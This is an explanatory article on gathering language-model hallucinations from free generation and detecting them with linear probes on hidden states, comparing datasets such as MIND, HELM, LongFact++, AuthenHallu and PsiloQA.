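# Collecting hallucinations from free generation and tracing them to a language model's internal states

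## What a language model computes while it writes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, computing the probability of every possible next piece and then picking one. Its prose is usually fluent whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call its statements hallucinations when they are false or when the document a user gave it to work from doesn't support them. Many hallucinations occur without anyone trying to provoke them, in free generation, where the prompt leaves the content up to the model, such as in an essay, a biography or an ordinary reply. Researchers have collected these errors, marked the wrong words, and searched the numbers the model computed while writing for anything that distinguishes those words from the rest.

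### One sentence, token by token

In an invented example, Elsa Varga is a botanist who was born in Szeged in 1947. A user asks a model for a short biography of her, and the model writes, "Elsa Varga was born in Szeged in 1952."

The model handles this sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word like "born" is usually one token. The year might be two, "19" and "52", in which case only the second is wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations. Their paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gives a similar example, in which the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the final "02".

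For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. The first comes from attention, which mixes in information from the current position and the ones before it. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the current position alone. In short:

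state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at a given token after a given layer. Its length depends on the model. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, reports vectors of 2,048 numbers for a model with 3 billion parameters and 5,120 for one with 14 billion. Attention only reaches backward, so the hidden states at "born" depend on the user's request and on "Elsa Varga was born", but not on anything the model writes afterwards.

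The model predicts the next token from the output of its last layer. Once the text has reached "in Szeged in 19", the model rescales the final hidden state at "19" and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole calculation as p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the final hidden state, LN the rescaling and W the matrix. If only three continuations were possible, with scores of 2.0 for "52", 1.8 for "47" and 0.5 for "49", their probabilities would be 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11.

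The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Before the softmax, it divides every score by a number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, and at 2 they become 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20.

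Here the model drew "52". It adds that token to the input and runs again to produce the full stop. If the next sentence gives Varga's age at some event, the model will compute it with 1952 in its input. The probabilities for "52" came from the hidden state at "19". The model computed the hidden state at "52" only afterwards, when it took "52" as input.

In this example the right year had a 40% chance, so a second run could easily have produced a correct sentence from the same model, request and hidden states. It is therefore a little imprecise to describe hallucinations as fixed features of a model. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat hallucination as a property of the combination of input, output, evidence available for checking, and unit being judged.

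### What a researcher can record

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a researcher can save every quantity described so far. The software for *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test collection) for hallucination detection, for example, stores the full prompt, the generated text and the number of tokens for each response. With each saved hidden state, it stores the token's text, its number in the vocabulary and its position counted from both ends. The file also includes the model's name, the layers and the sampling settings. Users choose which layers to keep and whether to include all the tokens, the first ones or the last. This helps limit the amount of data, since a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per state produces 204,800 numbers per token, or about 200 million for a thousand-token essay, even counting only one state per layer.

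Hidden states depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so a researcher who kept only the text can often recover them by feeding it through the same model. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) calls this forced decoding. It works on any text, including text that a different model or a person wrote, but the hidden states are then those of the model that processed the text, which may not be the one that made the error.

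Closed services, which run a company's model on the company's own computers, return much less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists options to return the logarithm of each output token's probability and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It lists no way to request hidden states. Some newer models don't provide even the probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, programmers can use the temperature and log probability settings only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Outsiders studying an error by either of those models therefore have little besides the text. Anthropic has also withdrawn some controls. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

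In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues warned that a move to closed services would shut out researchers without privileged access. Outsiders who study hidden states have to work on open models, and they mostly cannot check whether their results hold for the strongest closed ones.

### False, or unsupported

So far "wrong" has meant false about the world. Much of the research uses a different standard, whether a statement has support in a particular document, such as an article that the model has to summarise. The two standards can disagree in both directions. Suppose the user supplies a document about Varga, who was in fact born in 1947:

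| The document | The model writes | True? | Supported by the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 1947 | 1947 | yes | yes |
| gives no birth year | 1947 | yes | no |
| misprints the year as 1952 | 1952 | no | yes |
| gives 1947 | 1952 | no | no |

A true statement can still count as a hallucination, as in the second row. CH-Wang and colleagues judge statements only against the supplied source. One of their examples uses a passage about a man named Deckard who can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife. If a summary adds that the Nubian is a British domestic breed, the addition is true but counts as a hallucination, because the passage neither states nor implies it. A true statement can also contradict its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year.

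*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, and many researchers have kept those terms. They are less consistent about "extrinsic hallucination", so a reader has to check how each paper defines it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an "intrinsic" hallucination misrepresents the document's content and an "extrinsic" one adds material from outside it. *The Map of Misbelief* also uses "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input, but applies "extrinsic" to failures of the model's own knowledge.

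The choice of standard changes what a detector has to pick up. To spot an unsupported statement, the kind of error CH-Wang and colleagues study, a detector has to compare the text with a document in the prompt. Obeso and colleagues study errors such as a false birth year in a biography written without a source document. The prompt then contains nothing to compare with, so any warning sign must come from what the model learned in training. A good result on one kind of error is weak evidence about the other.

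### A linear probe

The usual tool for finding such signs in hidden states is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains separately from the language model. The simplest version is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one token in one layer, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a single number added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the token is wrong.

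For example, if a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1.5, the dot product of w and h would be 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, which is the probe's estimated probability that the token is wrong.

Training the probe requires tokens already marked as right or wrong. A standard procedure adjusts w and b until p is high for the wrong tokens and low for the right ones, without changing the language model. Running the trained probe takes very little time, under half a millisecond in *Grounding Probes*, so it can score tokens as the model writes them.

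Researchers often want one score for a whole name or date. Obeso and colleagues use the highest score of any token within it. If "19" gets 0.2 and "52" gets 0.73, the year gets 0.73. *Grounding Probes* instead averages the hidden states over the entire response and scores the average, which indicates whether the response contains an error but not where it is.

A more complex classifier might well score higher, but *Grounding Probes* repeats an argument from earlier work for using a linear one, which can recover only what the hidden states already encode in a simple form. A probe with several layers might compute the answer itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the language model.

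### Scoring a detector

A probe gives every item a score. The most common measure of how well these scores separate wrong items from right ones is the AUC, the chance that a random wrong item scores higher than a random right one. For example, a probe might give two wrong dates scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right dates scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The wrong date scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong date and a right one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

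Users of the detector must also choose a threshold above which it flags an item. Recall is the share of wrong items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags. A lower threshold raises both, so researchers often fix the false positive rate, commonly at 10%, and report recall at that rate. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87 and caught 65% of the hallucinated names, dates and similar items at a 10% false positive rate. A version that also trains small additions to the model's weights had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 72%.

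Even if a detector's recall, false positive rate and AUC stay the same, how far a user can trust its flags depends on prevalence, the share of items that are wrong. Suppose a detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 dates. If 100 of the dates are wrong, it flags 70 of them along with 90 of the 900 right ones, so 44% of its flags are correct. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 14 of them along with 98 right ones, so only one flag in eight is correct.

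Other measures, such as F1, change directly with prevalence. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark responses from Llama 2, a model from 2023, on three tasks. They found at least one unsupported passage in 28% of news summaries, 54% of restaurant descriptions and 70% of dialogue replies. They then scored a weighted coin that flagged responses at random. Its F1 was 0.43 on the summaries and 0.79 on the dialogue, though it used no information about either. The percentages partly depend on the number of worked examples in the prompts, which the team chose to get a balance of good and bad responses, so they don't measure how often Llama 2 erred in ordinary use.

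### Gathering errors and tracing them

Research on hallucinations in free generation involves two tasks. The first is to collect what a model writes, find the statements that are false or unsupported, and mark the tokens where the errors occur. The second is to link those tokens to the probabilities and hidden states the model computed while generating them.

Errors in the first task carry over to the second, because a probe learns what counts as a mistake only from the labels it trains on. Obeso and colleagues used another language model with web search to label their data. When they tested it on passages with planted mistakes, it caught 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Since the same process labelled the training and test data, they acknowledge that it limits both how good the probe can get and how far anyone can trust the probe's score.

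Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector that succeeds on synthetic errors, which someone has inserted on purpose, may not succeed on natural ones, which the model makes in ordinary use. They write a detector's score as S(d; B), a function of both the detector d and the benchmark B, so scores from differently built collections are not directly comparable.

Which words an annotator marks as wrong affects the probe's training data. If the annotator marks the whole phrase "born in Szeged in 1952", the data will include the hidden states at "born" and "Szeged" as examples of wrong tokens, though both words are right.

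## What makes a hallucination unprompted

Suppose a model asked for a biography writes "Elsa Varga was born in Szeged in 1952," and the year is wrong. An editor could produce the same sentence by changing the year in a correct one. If a researcher feeds both copies through the same model after the same request, the hidden states for this sentence will be the same.

Whether the model or an editor wrote the errors does matter in a collection of thousands of sentences. A model produces wrong years in proportion to their probabilities, so its errors are mostly words that had a fair chance of appearing. An editor who ignores those probabilities might write 1949, which had an 11% chance in the earlier example, or 1873, which the model would almost never have written. A probe trained on the editor's sentences could learn to recognise improbable words and still miss the model's own errors.

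Whether a hallucination is unprompted depends on two separate factors, pressure and authorship. Pressure is how much the input raises the chance of an error. Authorship is whether the model itself sampled the wrong words. A hallucination is clearly unprompted when the pressure is low and the model sampled the wrong words itself.

### From a blank page to an edited one

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, prompted sixteen open models with almost nothing, using short openings that name no topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. They also left out the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Just over half of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, fell under programming or mathematics. Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%.

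Kwon and Zou sorted the 256,000 texts by topic and difficulty but did not check whether they were true. Much of this writing would be hard to check anyway, because a scene from a novel, for example, makes no claims about the world. Generating text this way puts very little pressure on the model, but it is also far from ordinary use. When the researchers restored the chat template, the models often replied to an opening like "Let's think step by step" with a question about what the user would like to think about.

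An unfinished encyclopedia article puts slightly more pressure on a model to invent details, because it fixes the topic and calls for specific facts. An open request, such as one for a biography of Varga, also implies that there is something to tell, so a model that admits ignorance hasn't done what the user asked.

Questions from real users are harder to classify as prompting hallucinations or not, since some are simple and others contain false assumptions or tricks. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, prefer them to questions written by researchers, which they consider too simple and too alike. Their argument concerns realism and doesn't establish how strongly any particular question encourages the model to hallucinate.

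Pressure rises again when a researcher withholds information needed to answer the question. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) generated questions from Wikipedia passages and had models answer them without seeing the passages. The strongest pressure is an instruction to make something up. Ren and colleagues quote one from an earlier benchmark, HaluEval, which told ChatGPT to "write a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT chose the words, but it was following the instruction by answering falsely, so its hidden states could reflect the instruction as much as any gap in its knowledge.

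With an edited text, pressure no longer applies, because no model was generating anything when the error appeared.

### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks into three classes by where their errors come from. Natural benchmarks collect what models write in the intended task and look for errors afterwards. Semi-natural ones also use errors that the model made itself, but their builders changed or selected the conditions to make errors likelier. Synthetic benchmarks create the errors, or the misleading evidence, directly. Applied to the cases above, the classes come out roughly as follows:

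| Case | Who chose the wrong words? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Near-empty input | the model | natural, though no ordinary task looks like it |
| Unfinished article | the model | natural |
| Open request | the model | natural or semi-natural, depending on the wording |
| Real user's question | the model | natural, unless someone picked out the hard ones |
| Question without its needed context | the model | semi-natural |
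| Instruction to invent | the model, as told | synthetic |
| Edited text | an editor | synthetic |

The synthetic class covers quite different kinds of data. Belikova and Rykov include FaithEval, a benchmark that gives models contradictory, unanswerable or counterfactual documents. The documents are artificial, but the model writes its own answer, so researchers studying hidden states have more reason to group it with the withheld passages than with edited text.

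Labels for the same dataset can also vary. Rykov and colleagues call their dataset "synthetic" in a heading and "natural" in a table, and Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on it, later class it as semi-natural. Each label is partly justified, because a model generated the questions, other models made the errors unaided, and the researchers arranged the conditions.

A single sentence can make a request hard to classify. Obeso and colleagues wanted text rich in hallucinations, so they ended their long-form prompts with "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible", followed by a list that included names, numbers and dates. The sentence doesn't ask for anything false, and an ordinary user might well write it, but it rules out the vague answer that a model could safely give.

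Such a request could produce more errors by making the answer longer or by raising the error rate. Suppose a model gives 10 checkable details without the request, one of them wrong, and 40 with it. If 4 of the 40 are wrong, the answer is longer but the error rate is still 10%. If 12 are wrong, the error rate has risen to 30% because the request pushed the model into details it didn't know. Running the same prompts with and without the request would show which happened. Given the purpose of the prompts, "semi-natural" seems the safer label.

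CH-Wang and colleagues instead adjusted the sampling to ensure a mix of good and bad responses. For each token, they kept only the two most probable candidates and sampled between them at a temperature of 1. In the Varga example, this would remove "49" and raise the probability of "52" from 0.49 to 0.55 and of "47" from 0.40 to 0.45. This setting allows more errors than always taking the top token when that token is right, and fewer than unrestricted sampling when the wrong tokens rank below the top two.

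It seems more informative to call these responses natural errors whose rate was controlled through the sampling settings than to call them semi-natural. The prompts asked for faithful text, and every wrong word was the model's first or second candidate. Belikova and Rykov's definition, read literally, might still make them semi-natural, because sampling settings are among the conditions of generation.

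Selecting which questions to include can have a similar effect without any change to the prompt or settings. HaluEval-Wild keeps real users' queries that are likely to make models fail, which is why Belikova and Rykov class it as semi-natural. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each short trivia question and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. That gives clean labels, but it leaves out cases like Varga's birth year, where the same model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

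### Sampled errors against edited ones

CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether authorship matters in practice. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three tasks in which the prompt contains the source:

- **News summaries.** The model received an article from CNN or the Daily Mail followed by "TL;DR:", and the team kept the first three sentences it wrote.
- **Dialogue.** The prompt contained a conversation, a sentence of knowledge to use in the next reply, and two worked examples.
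- **Restaurant descriptions.** The prompt listed attributes such as a restaurant's name and price range, after nine worked examples.

This produced 4,684 sampled summaries, 924 replies and 4,998 restaurant descriptions. Three annotators checked each one, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it. Their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination was moderate. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for the summaries, 0.50 for the replies and 0.55 for the descriptions. The summaries were probably the hardest to judge because annotators had to compare them with a whole article.

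The edited sets contained 1,778 summaries, 2,846 replies and 9,950 descriptions, half of them with errors. The summaries came from BUMP, an earlier dataset in which people had altered human-written summaries so that they no longer matched the article.

For the other two tasks, the team kept the reply and changed the source. One reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The original source described him as one of the century's most significant cultural icons, but the altered source describes him as one of its least well-known musicians, so the reply contradicts it. For the restaurants, the team removed or replaced randomly chosen attributes. If "pub" is removed from the list, the source no longer supports a description that mentions "Clowns pub".

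Llama 2 wrote none of the text in the edited sets, including the correct half. The team obtained its hidden states by forced decoding, then trained probes to predict whether a response contained any hallucination. The probes in this comparison take a weighted average of a response's hidden states at each layer and combine the layers' predictions. Their F1 scores, with the weighted coin for comparison, were:

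| Task | Trained on sampled, tested on sampled | Trained on edited, tested on sampled | Coin, tested on sampled | Trained on sampled, tested on edited | Trained on edited, tested on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on edited errors detected sampled errors no better than random guessing. Its F1 was 0.71, but a detector that flags every description would score almost the same. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.70 when 54% of the descriptions contain an error. The same probe scored 0.99 on edited errors, so testing it only on those would have greatly overstated how well it detects sampled ones.

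Results on the other tasks were more mixed. The probe trained on edited errors beat chance on sampled ones by only 0.04 for dialogue, but by 0.23 for news summaries, even though it had less training data there than the probe trained on sampled errors. For dialogue and restaurants, transfer worked much better in the opposite direction, with probes trained on sampled errors scoring 0.90 and 0.94 on edited ones.

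The F1 of 0.17 for news summaries is low. About half of the edited summaries contain an error, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.67. If the probe's flags were at least as accurate as random ones, a score of 0.17 means that it caught only about a tenth of the altered summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between their annotation instructions and BUMP's may explain the low score.

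That caveat doesn't apply to the other two tasks, for which the team made its own edits and matched the sizes of the training sets. But even in those tasks, the edited and sampled data differ in several ways, including who wrote the text and which kinds of error it contains, so the experiment doesn't show which difference hurt the probes.

The probes also transferred poorly between tasks when all the errors were sampled. In a separate test with equal amounts of training data, a probe trained and tested on restaurant descriptions had an F1 of 0.86. On the same descriptions, a probe trained on dialogue scored 0.71 and one trained on news summaries scored 0.06. So Llama 2's own errors from a different task were no more useful for training than edited errors from the same task. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have learned quirks of its task or dataset, or that there may be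 no consistent signal of hallucination. Either way, their results are better evidence that these probes were fragile than that editing is uniquely harmful.

### Choosing a sentence and writing one

Researchers also use constructed errors to test which of several sentences a model gives the highest probability. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* with a method called FACTOR. They took true sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and experts' answers, and had OpenAI's InstructGPT write false variations. In one example, InstructGPT changed the year that a man named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu, replacing 1985 with 1987.

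For each example, the model being tested scores one true sentence and three false ones:

score(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|

Here t is the text before the sentence, c is the sentence and |c| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length keeps short sentences from scoring higher merely because they are short. The model gets the example right if the true sentence has the highest score. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and the best model tested reached 58.0% on Wikipedia. All the models tested are older than Llama 2.

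The team then checked whether these preferences carried over to free writing. They cut each sentence where its true and false versions diverge, for example after "After completing his term, he", and had GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B continue it. For each model, they used 100 pairs in which it had preferred the true sentence and 100 in which it had preferred the false one, and generated three continuations per pair. Annotators marked whether each continuation stated the fact correctly, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

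The models' preferences predicted what they wrote. Among continuations that mentioned the fact, OPT-66B stated it correctly 46.6% of the time when it had preferred the true sentence and 4.6% when it had preferred the false one. For GPT-J 6B the figures were 30.0% and 10.5%. The two models predicted Wikipedia text about equally well, but OPT-66B scored higher on FACTOR and was also right more often in free writing (38.8% against 24.8%).

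Still, even when they had preferred the true sentence, both models were wrong more often than right in their own writing. This can happen because a constructed pair tests the model against only one error, while the model can make any error when it writes freely. In the Varga example, an editor might pair the correct year, 1947, with 1949. The model gives "47" a probability of 0.40 and "49" only 0.11, so it passes the test. But its most probable continuation is "52", which the editor didn't think of, and it will write a wrong year in 60% of runs.

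### The case for synthetic errors

The same experiment also shows that models writing freely often don't mention the fact being tested. GPT-J 6B left it out of 59.5% of its continuations and OPT-66B left it out of 54.3%, even though the text they were given stopped just before it. A researcher who wants 100 usable continuations therefore has to sample about 220 to 250. Muhlgay and colleagues add that free writing over-represents common facts, since models seldom mention rare ones. With constructed sentences, the researcher decides which facts to test.

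Synthetic data also helps when errors are scarce. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in scientific peer reviews, annotators checked 1,161 real reviews and found only 20 hallucinations. Twenty examples are too few to train much on, so the researchers fine-tuned language models as detectors, rather than training probes, and used only inserted errors. The best detector, Qwen3-32B, found all 20 real errors but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews.

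This is evidence of transfer, which CH-Wang and colleagues mostly failed to find, but it is less impressive than the 100% recall suggests. A detector that misses one error in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. If each error was in a separate review, the detector also flagged about 250 sound reviews, so only about one flag in fourteen was correct.

Inserting the same wrong words that a model would produce itself may not be enough to improve transfer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a calculation error, with 10,000 candidate errors for each attempt drawn from the program used to insert mistakes. The candidates included nearly all of the model's actual errors, and the program often gave those errors a high probability. Training on inserted errors still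 failed to get models to correct themselves. Correcting an error is a different task from detecting one, so this result is only indirect evidence about detection.

The strongest argument for synthetic errors is that the researcher knows where they all are. A person who checks a sample of the labels on natural text can find wrong labels, but not errors that the labelling missed. Obeso and colleagues could estimate how much their labelling missed only because they had planted 904 errors and recorded the location of each. They warn that the estimate may be too optimistic, since facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models make up.

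However, known labels can take a lot of work to produce. CH-Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT alter the source sentences for their dialogue task, but they had to correct so many of its attempts by hand that they later called the process inefficient.

Some researchers use both inserted and natural errors. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for mistakes in the mathematical optimisation models that language models write, starts from 484 verified examples. It tests detectors on correct versions, versions with one inserted error, and language models' own attempts at the same problems. Each inserted error has a known, precise type. Natural errors often occur together and affect one another, and the experts who labelled them found the finer types hard to tell apart. *OptArgus* therefore scores detectors on natural errors only by whether they recognise that the output is wrong and identify the broad category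 of error.

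## How errors are gathered from free generation

Researchers usually gather a model's own errors by letting it continue an existing article, asking it for long answers, searching logs of real conversations, or asking it questions it will probably get wrong. Each method turns up some kinds of error more often than others.

### Continuing an encyclopedia article

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, describe a method called MIND, which produces labelled errors without any human checking:

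1. Take an article from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Run a program that finds entities (names, places, dates and so on) and pick one at random, skipping the article's first sentence and any entity that opens a sentence.
3. Cut the article just before that entity and have the model continue it, keeping only the first sentence it writes.
4. Save the model's hidden states from that run.
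5. Check whether the continuation starts with the original entity. If it does, label it as correct, and if the entity is missing, label it as a hallucination.

Each record contains the model's identity, the original article, the continuation, the hidden states and the label.

Suppose Elsa Varga's article includes the sentence "She was born in Szeged in 1947." The program picks "Szeged", a city in southern Hungary, so the model sees everything up to "She was born in". Here are five ways it might go on:

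| Continuation | True? | MIND's label |
|---|---|---|
| Szeged in 1947. | yes | correct |
| Debrecen in 1947. | no | hallucination |
| southern Hungary in 1947. | yes | hallucination |
| Szeged in 1952. | no | correct |
| 1947 in Szeged. | yes | none or hallucination |

The third continuation is true, but it is labeled a hallucination because it doesn't contain the word "Szeged". The fourth has the wrong year but passes, because the rule applies only to the entity where the text was cut. The label for the fifth, "1947 in Szeged", depends on which of the paper's two rules is used. In the main text, a continuation is a hallucination only if the entity doesn't appear in it at all, which leaves the fifth without a label. The pseudocode in the appendix labels every continuation that doesn't start with the entity as a hallucination, including the fifth.

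The labels partly measure whether the model followed the Wikipedia article's wording. Models usually train on Wikipedia, and one that has memorised the article can get the label "correct" by reciting it. The method also gives the model an unusually good start, because human editors wrote everything before the point where the article is cut off. When a model writes a long answer of its own, it often has to build on its earlier mistakes.

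MIND's advantage is that repeating it for each new model takes almost no work. The detector that Su and colleagues trained stopped improving at about 4,000 examples, so the method doesn't need a huge dataset either.

To test the detector against more reliable labels, the MIND team also built HELM, a benchmark of continuations checked by people. They gave six open models (Falcon-40B, GPT-J-6B, OPT-6.7B and three versions of Llama 2) the title and first sentence of Wikipedia articles that MIND hadn't used, and had them continue the text. Annotators split the passages into sentences and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google if Wikipedia had nothing relevant. When a sentence was wrong, they marked where the error was. Two people labelled every sentence, and the team kept only the sentences on which both agreed.

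HELM comes with the hidden states and attention values from the original runs, so users don't have to recompute them. Its main bias comes from the agreement rule, which removes borderline sentences and probably makes the benchmark easier than ordinary text.

The published sentence counts for HELM don't match. The table's rows add up to 3,437 sentences, but its printed total is 3,582, and the total in the text is 3,342. The rows do add up to the printed total of 1,494 hallucinated sentences, so the 145 extra sentences in the table's printed total are all counted as correct. Between 42% and 45% of the sentences contain an error, depending on which total is right.

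### Asking for long answers

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information, but found that it often drew vague and generic answers. They therefore wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger and has four groups of prompts:

- Topics: Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 narrow subjects, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a language model wrote 20 questions about each.
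- Biographies: 500 prompts ask about notable people.
- Citations: about 1,000 prompts on research topics ask for references throughout the answer.
- Law: 500 prompts ask for the facts behind well-known American court cases.

The topic questions make up about 90% of the set. The researchers added a request for names, numbers and dates to each prompt, then sampled one answer of up to 2,048 tokens from each model.

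They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which collects mostly errors to which the model assigns a higher probability than the correct answer, and few of the unlucky draws that occur at higher temperatures. In the earlier example, this setting raises the probability of "52" from 0.49 to 0.88 and lowers that of "47" from 0.40 to 0.12, so the model would write Varga's wrong birth year in nearly nine runs out of ten. If the right year had been slightly more probable instead, the error would have become rare.

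Refusals also affect which errors are collected. When Obeso and colleagues tried less famous court cases, the models often declined to answer, so the team kept to famous ones. They also removed explicit refusals from the biographies. Excluding refusals makes sense for training a probe, since they contain no names or dates to label. But the remaining errors all concern subjects the model did write about, so their frequency doesn't show how often the model errs across all requests.

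How refusals are counted can change which model looks worst. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how often five models recommend software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%, but the lowest per response, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding refusals would raise its rate per response to about 3.1%.

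Unlike HELM, LongFact++ is only a set of prompts, and the data Obeso and colleagues made with it consists of answers and labels. To train a probe on the answers, a researcher has to compute the hidden states by forced decoding. To train probes for their two main models, the team pooled about 25,000 answers from five models, so each probe trained mostly on text written by other models.

### Searching real conversations

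Ren and colleagues, who prefer real users' questions, built their benchmark, AuthenHallu, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations between people and 25 models from April to August 2023. They narrowed it down in stages:

| What they kept | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| The full log | 1,000,000 |
| English conversations with exactly two queries and replies, and queries of 3 to 156 words, without redacted names, unsafe content, duplicates or missing text | about 48,000 |
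| Groups of similar queries, leaving out those mainly about stories or code | about 25,600 |
| The most typical conversations in each remaining group, in proportion to its size | 400 |

Annotators then checked all 800 replies by hand and found errors in 251 of them, or 31.4%.

That figure is based on a broad definition of hallucination. Only 157 of the 251 replies conflicted with known facts, or about 20% of all replies in the set. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request and 9 with the conversation. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamines are. Such a reply doesn't answer the request, but it may contain no false statements, so a researcher interested in falsehoods should start from the 157.

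AuthenHallu contains real conversations, but they aren't a random sample because of how they were filtered. Choosing the conversations nearest the centre of each topic group leaves out unusual questions, and the limit of two exchanges leaves out single questions and long discussions. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of topics. The rate was 60% for conversations about mathematics and for those about dates and time, but zero for six groups, including jokes and greetings.

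The sample also comes from old models. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, wrote the responses in 46% of the conversations, so the 31.4% is weak evidence about the models people use today.

Old chat logs rarely include hidden states, because the services that kept them had no reason to save so much data. Researchers have to recompute the states by forced decoding, which requires the weights of the model that wrote the reply. About 93% of AuthenHallu's conversations came from models with public weights. The other 28 conversations came from closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Researchers can still run those replies through an open model, but Belikova and Rykov ask them to report doing so, because the states then come from a model that didn't write the reply.

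Even with public weights, a researcher may be unable to recompute the internal states behind a logged reply. A name like "vicuna-13b" doesn't identify a particular release, and the model may have received hidden instructions or formatting that the log leaves out. If the researcher gets any of this wrong, the recomputed states will differ from the original ones.

### Making the questions hard

Researchers can collect many errors quickly by withholding information from the models they test, as Rykov and colleagues did for their dataset, PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote three questions of varying difficulty and their expected answers from each Wikipedia passage, in 14 languages, and 24 models answered the questions without the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the expected answer, and marked the words that didn't agree with them.

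The team removed answers with faulty markings, then used another model to remove refusals, subjective questions, and questions that made no sense without the passage. These filters took out 6,575 examples and left 63,792 for training.

The withheld passage makes the answers easy to check because it contains the relevant fact. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labelling at $535, less than a cent per answer. They estimated that human labelling of a comparable set of 5,934 answers cost about $3,000, or 50 cents each. But GPT-4o also wrote the questions and the expected answers, so a mistake in an expected answer can carry over into the labels. The GPT-4o-labelled set also covers only answers to questions, not summaries or other long texts in which models hallucinate.

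Because the method is designed to produce errors, correct answers are scarce. Huang and Lane (2026) report in *SHAM-Bench* that 96% of PsiloQA's training examples contain an error, while Rykov and colleagues report about 14,000 error-free examples. Both figures can't be right for the same data, because a 96% error rate in training would leave fewer than 9,000 error-free examples in the whole dataset, even if every validation and test example were correct. Huang and Lane may have counted only part of the data, such as the English examples. By either count, errors are far more common in PsiloQA than in most writing.

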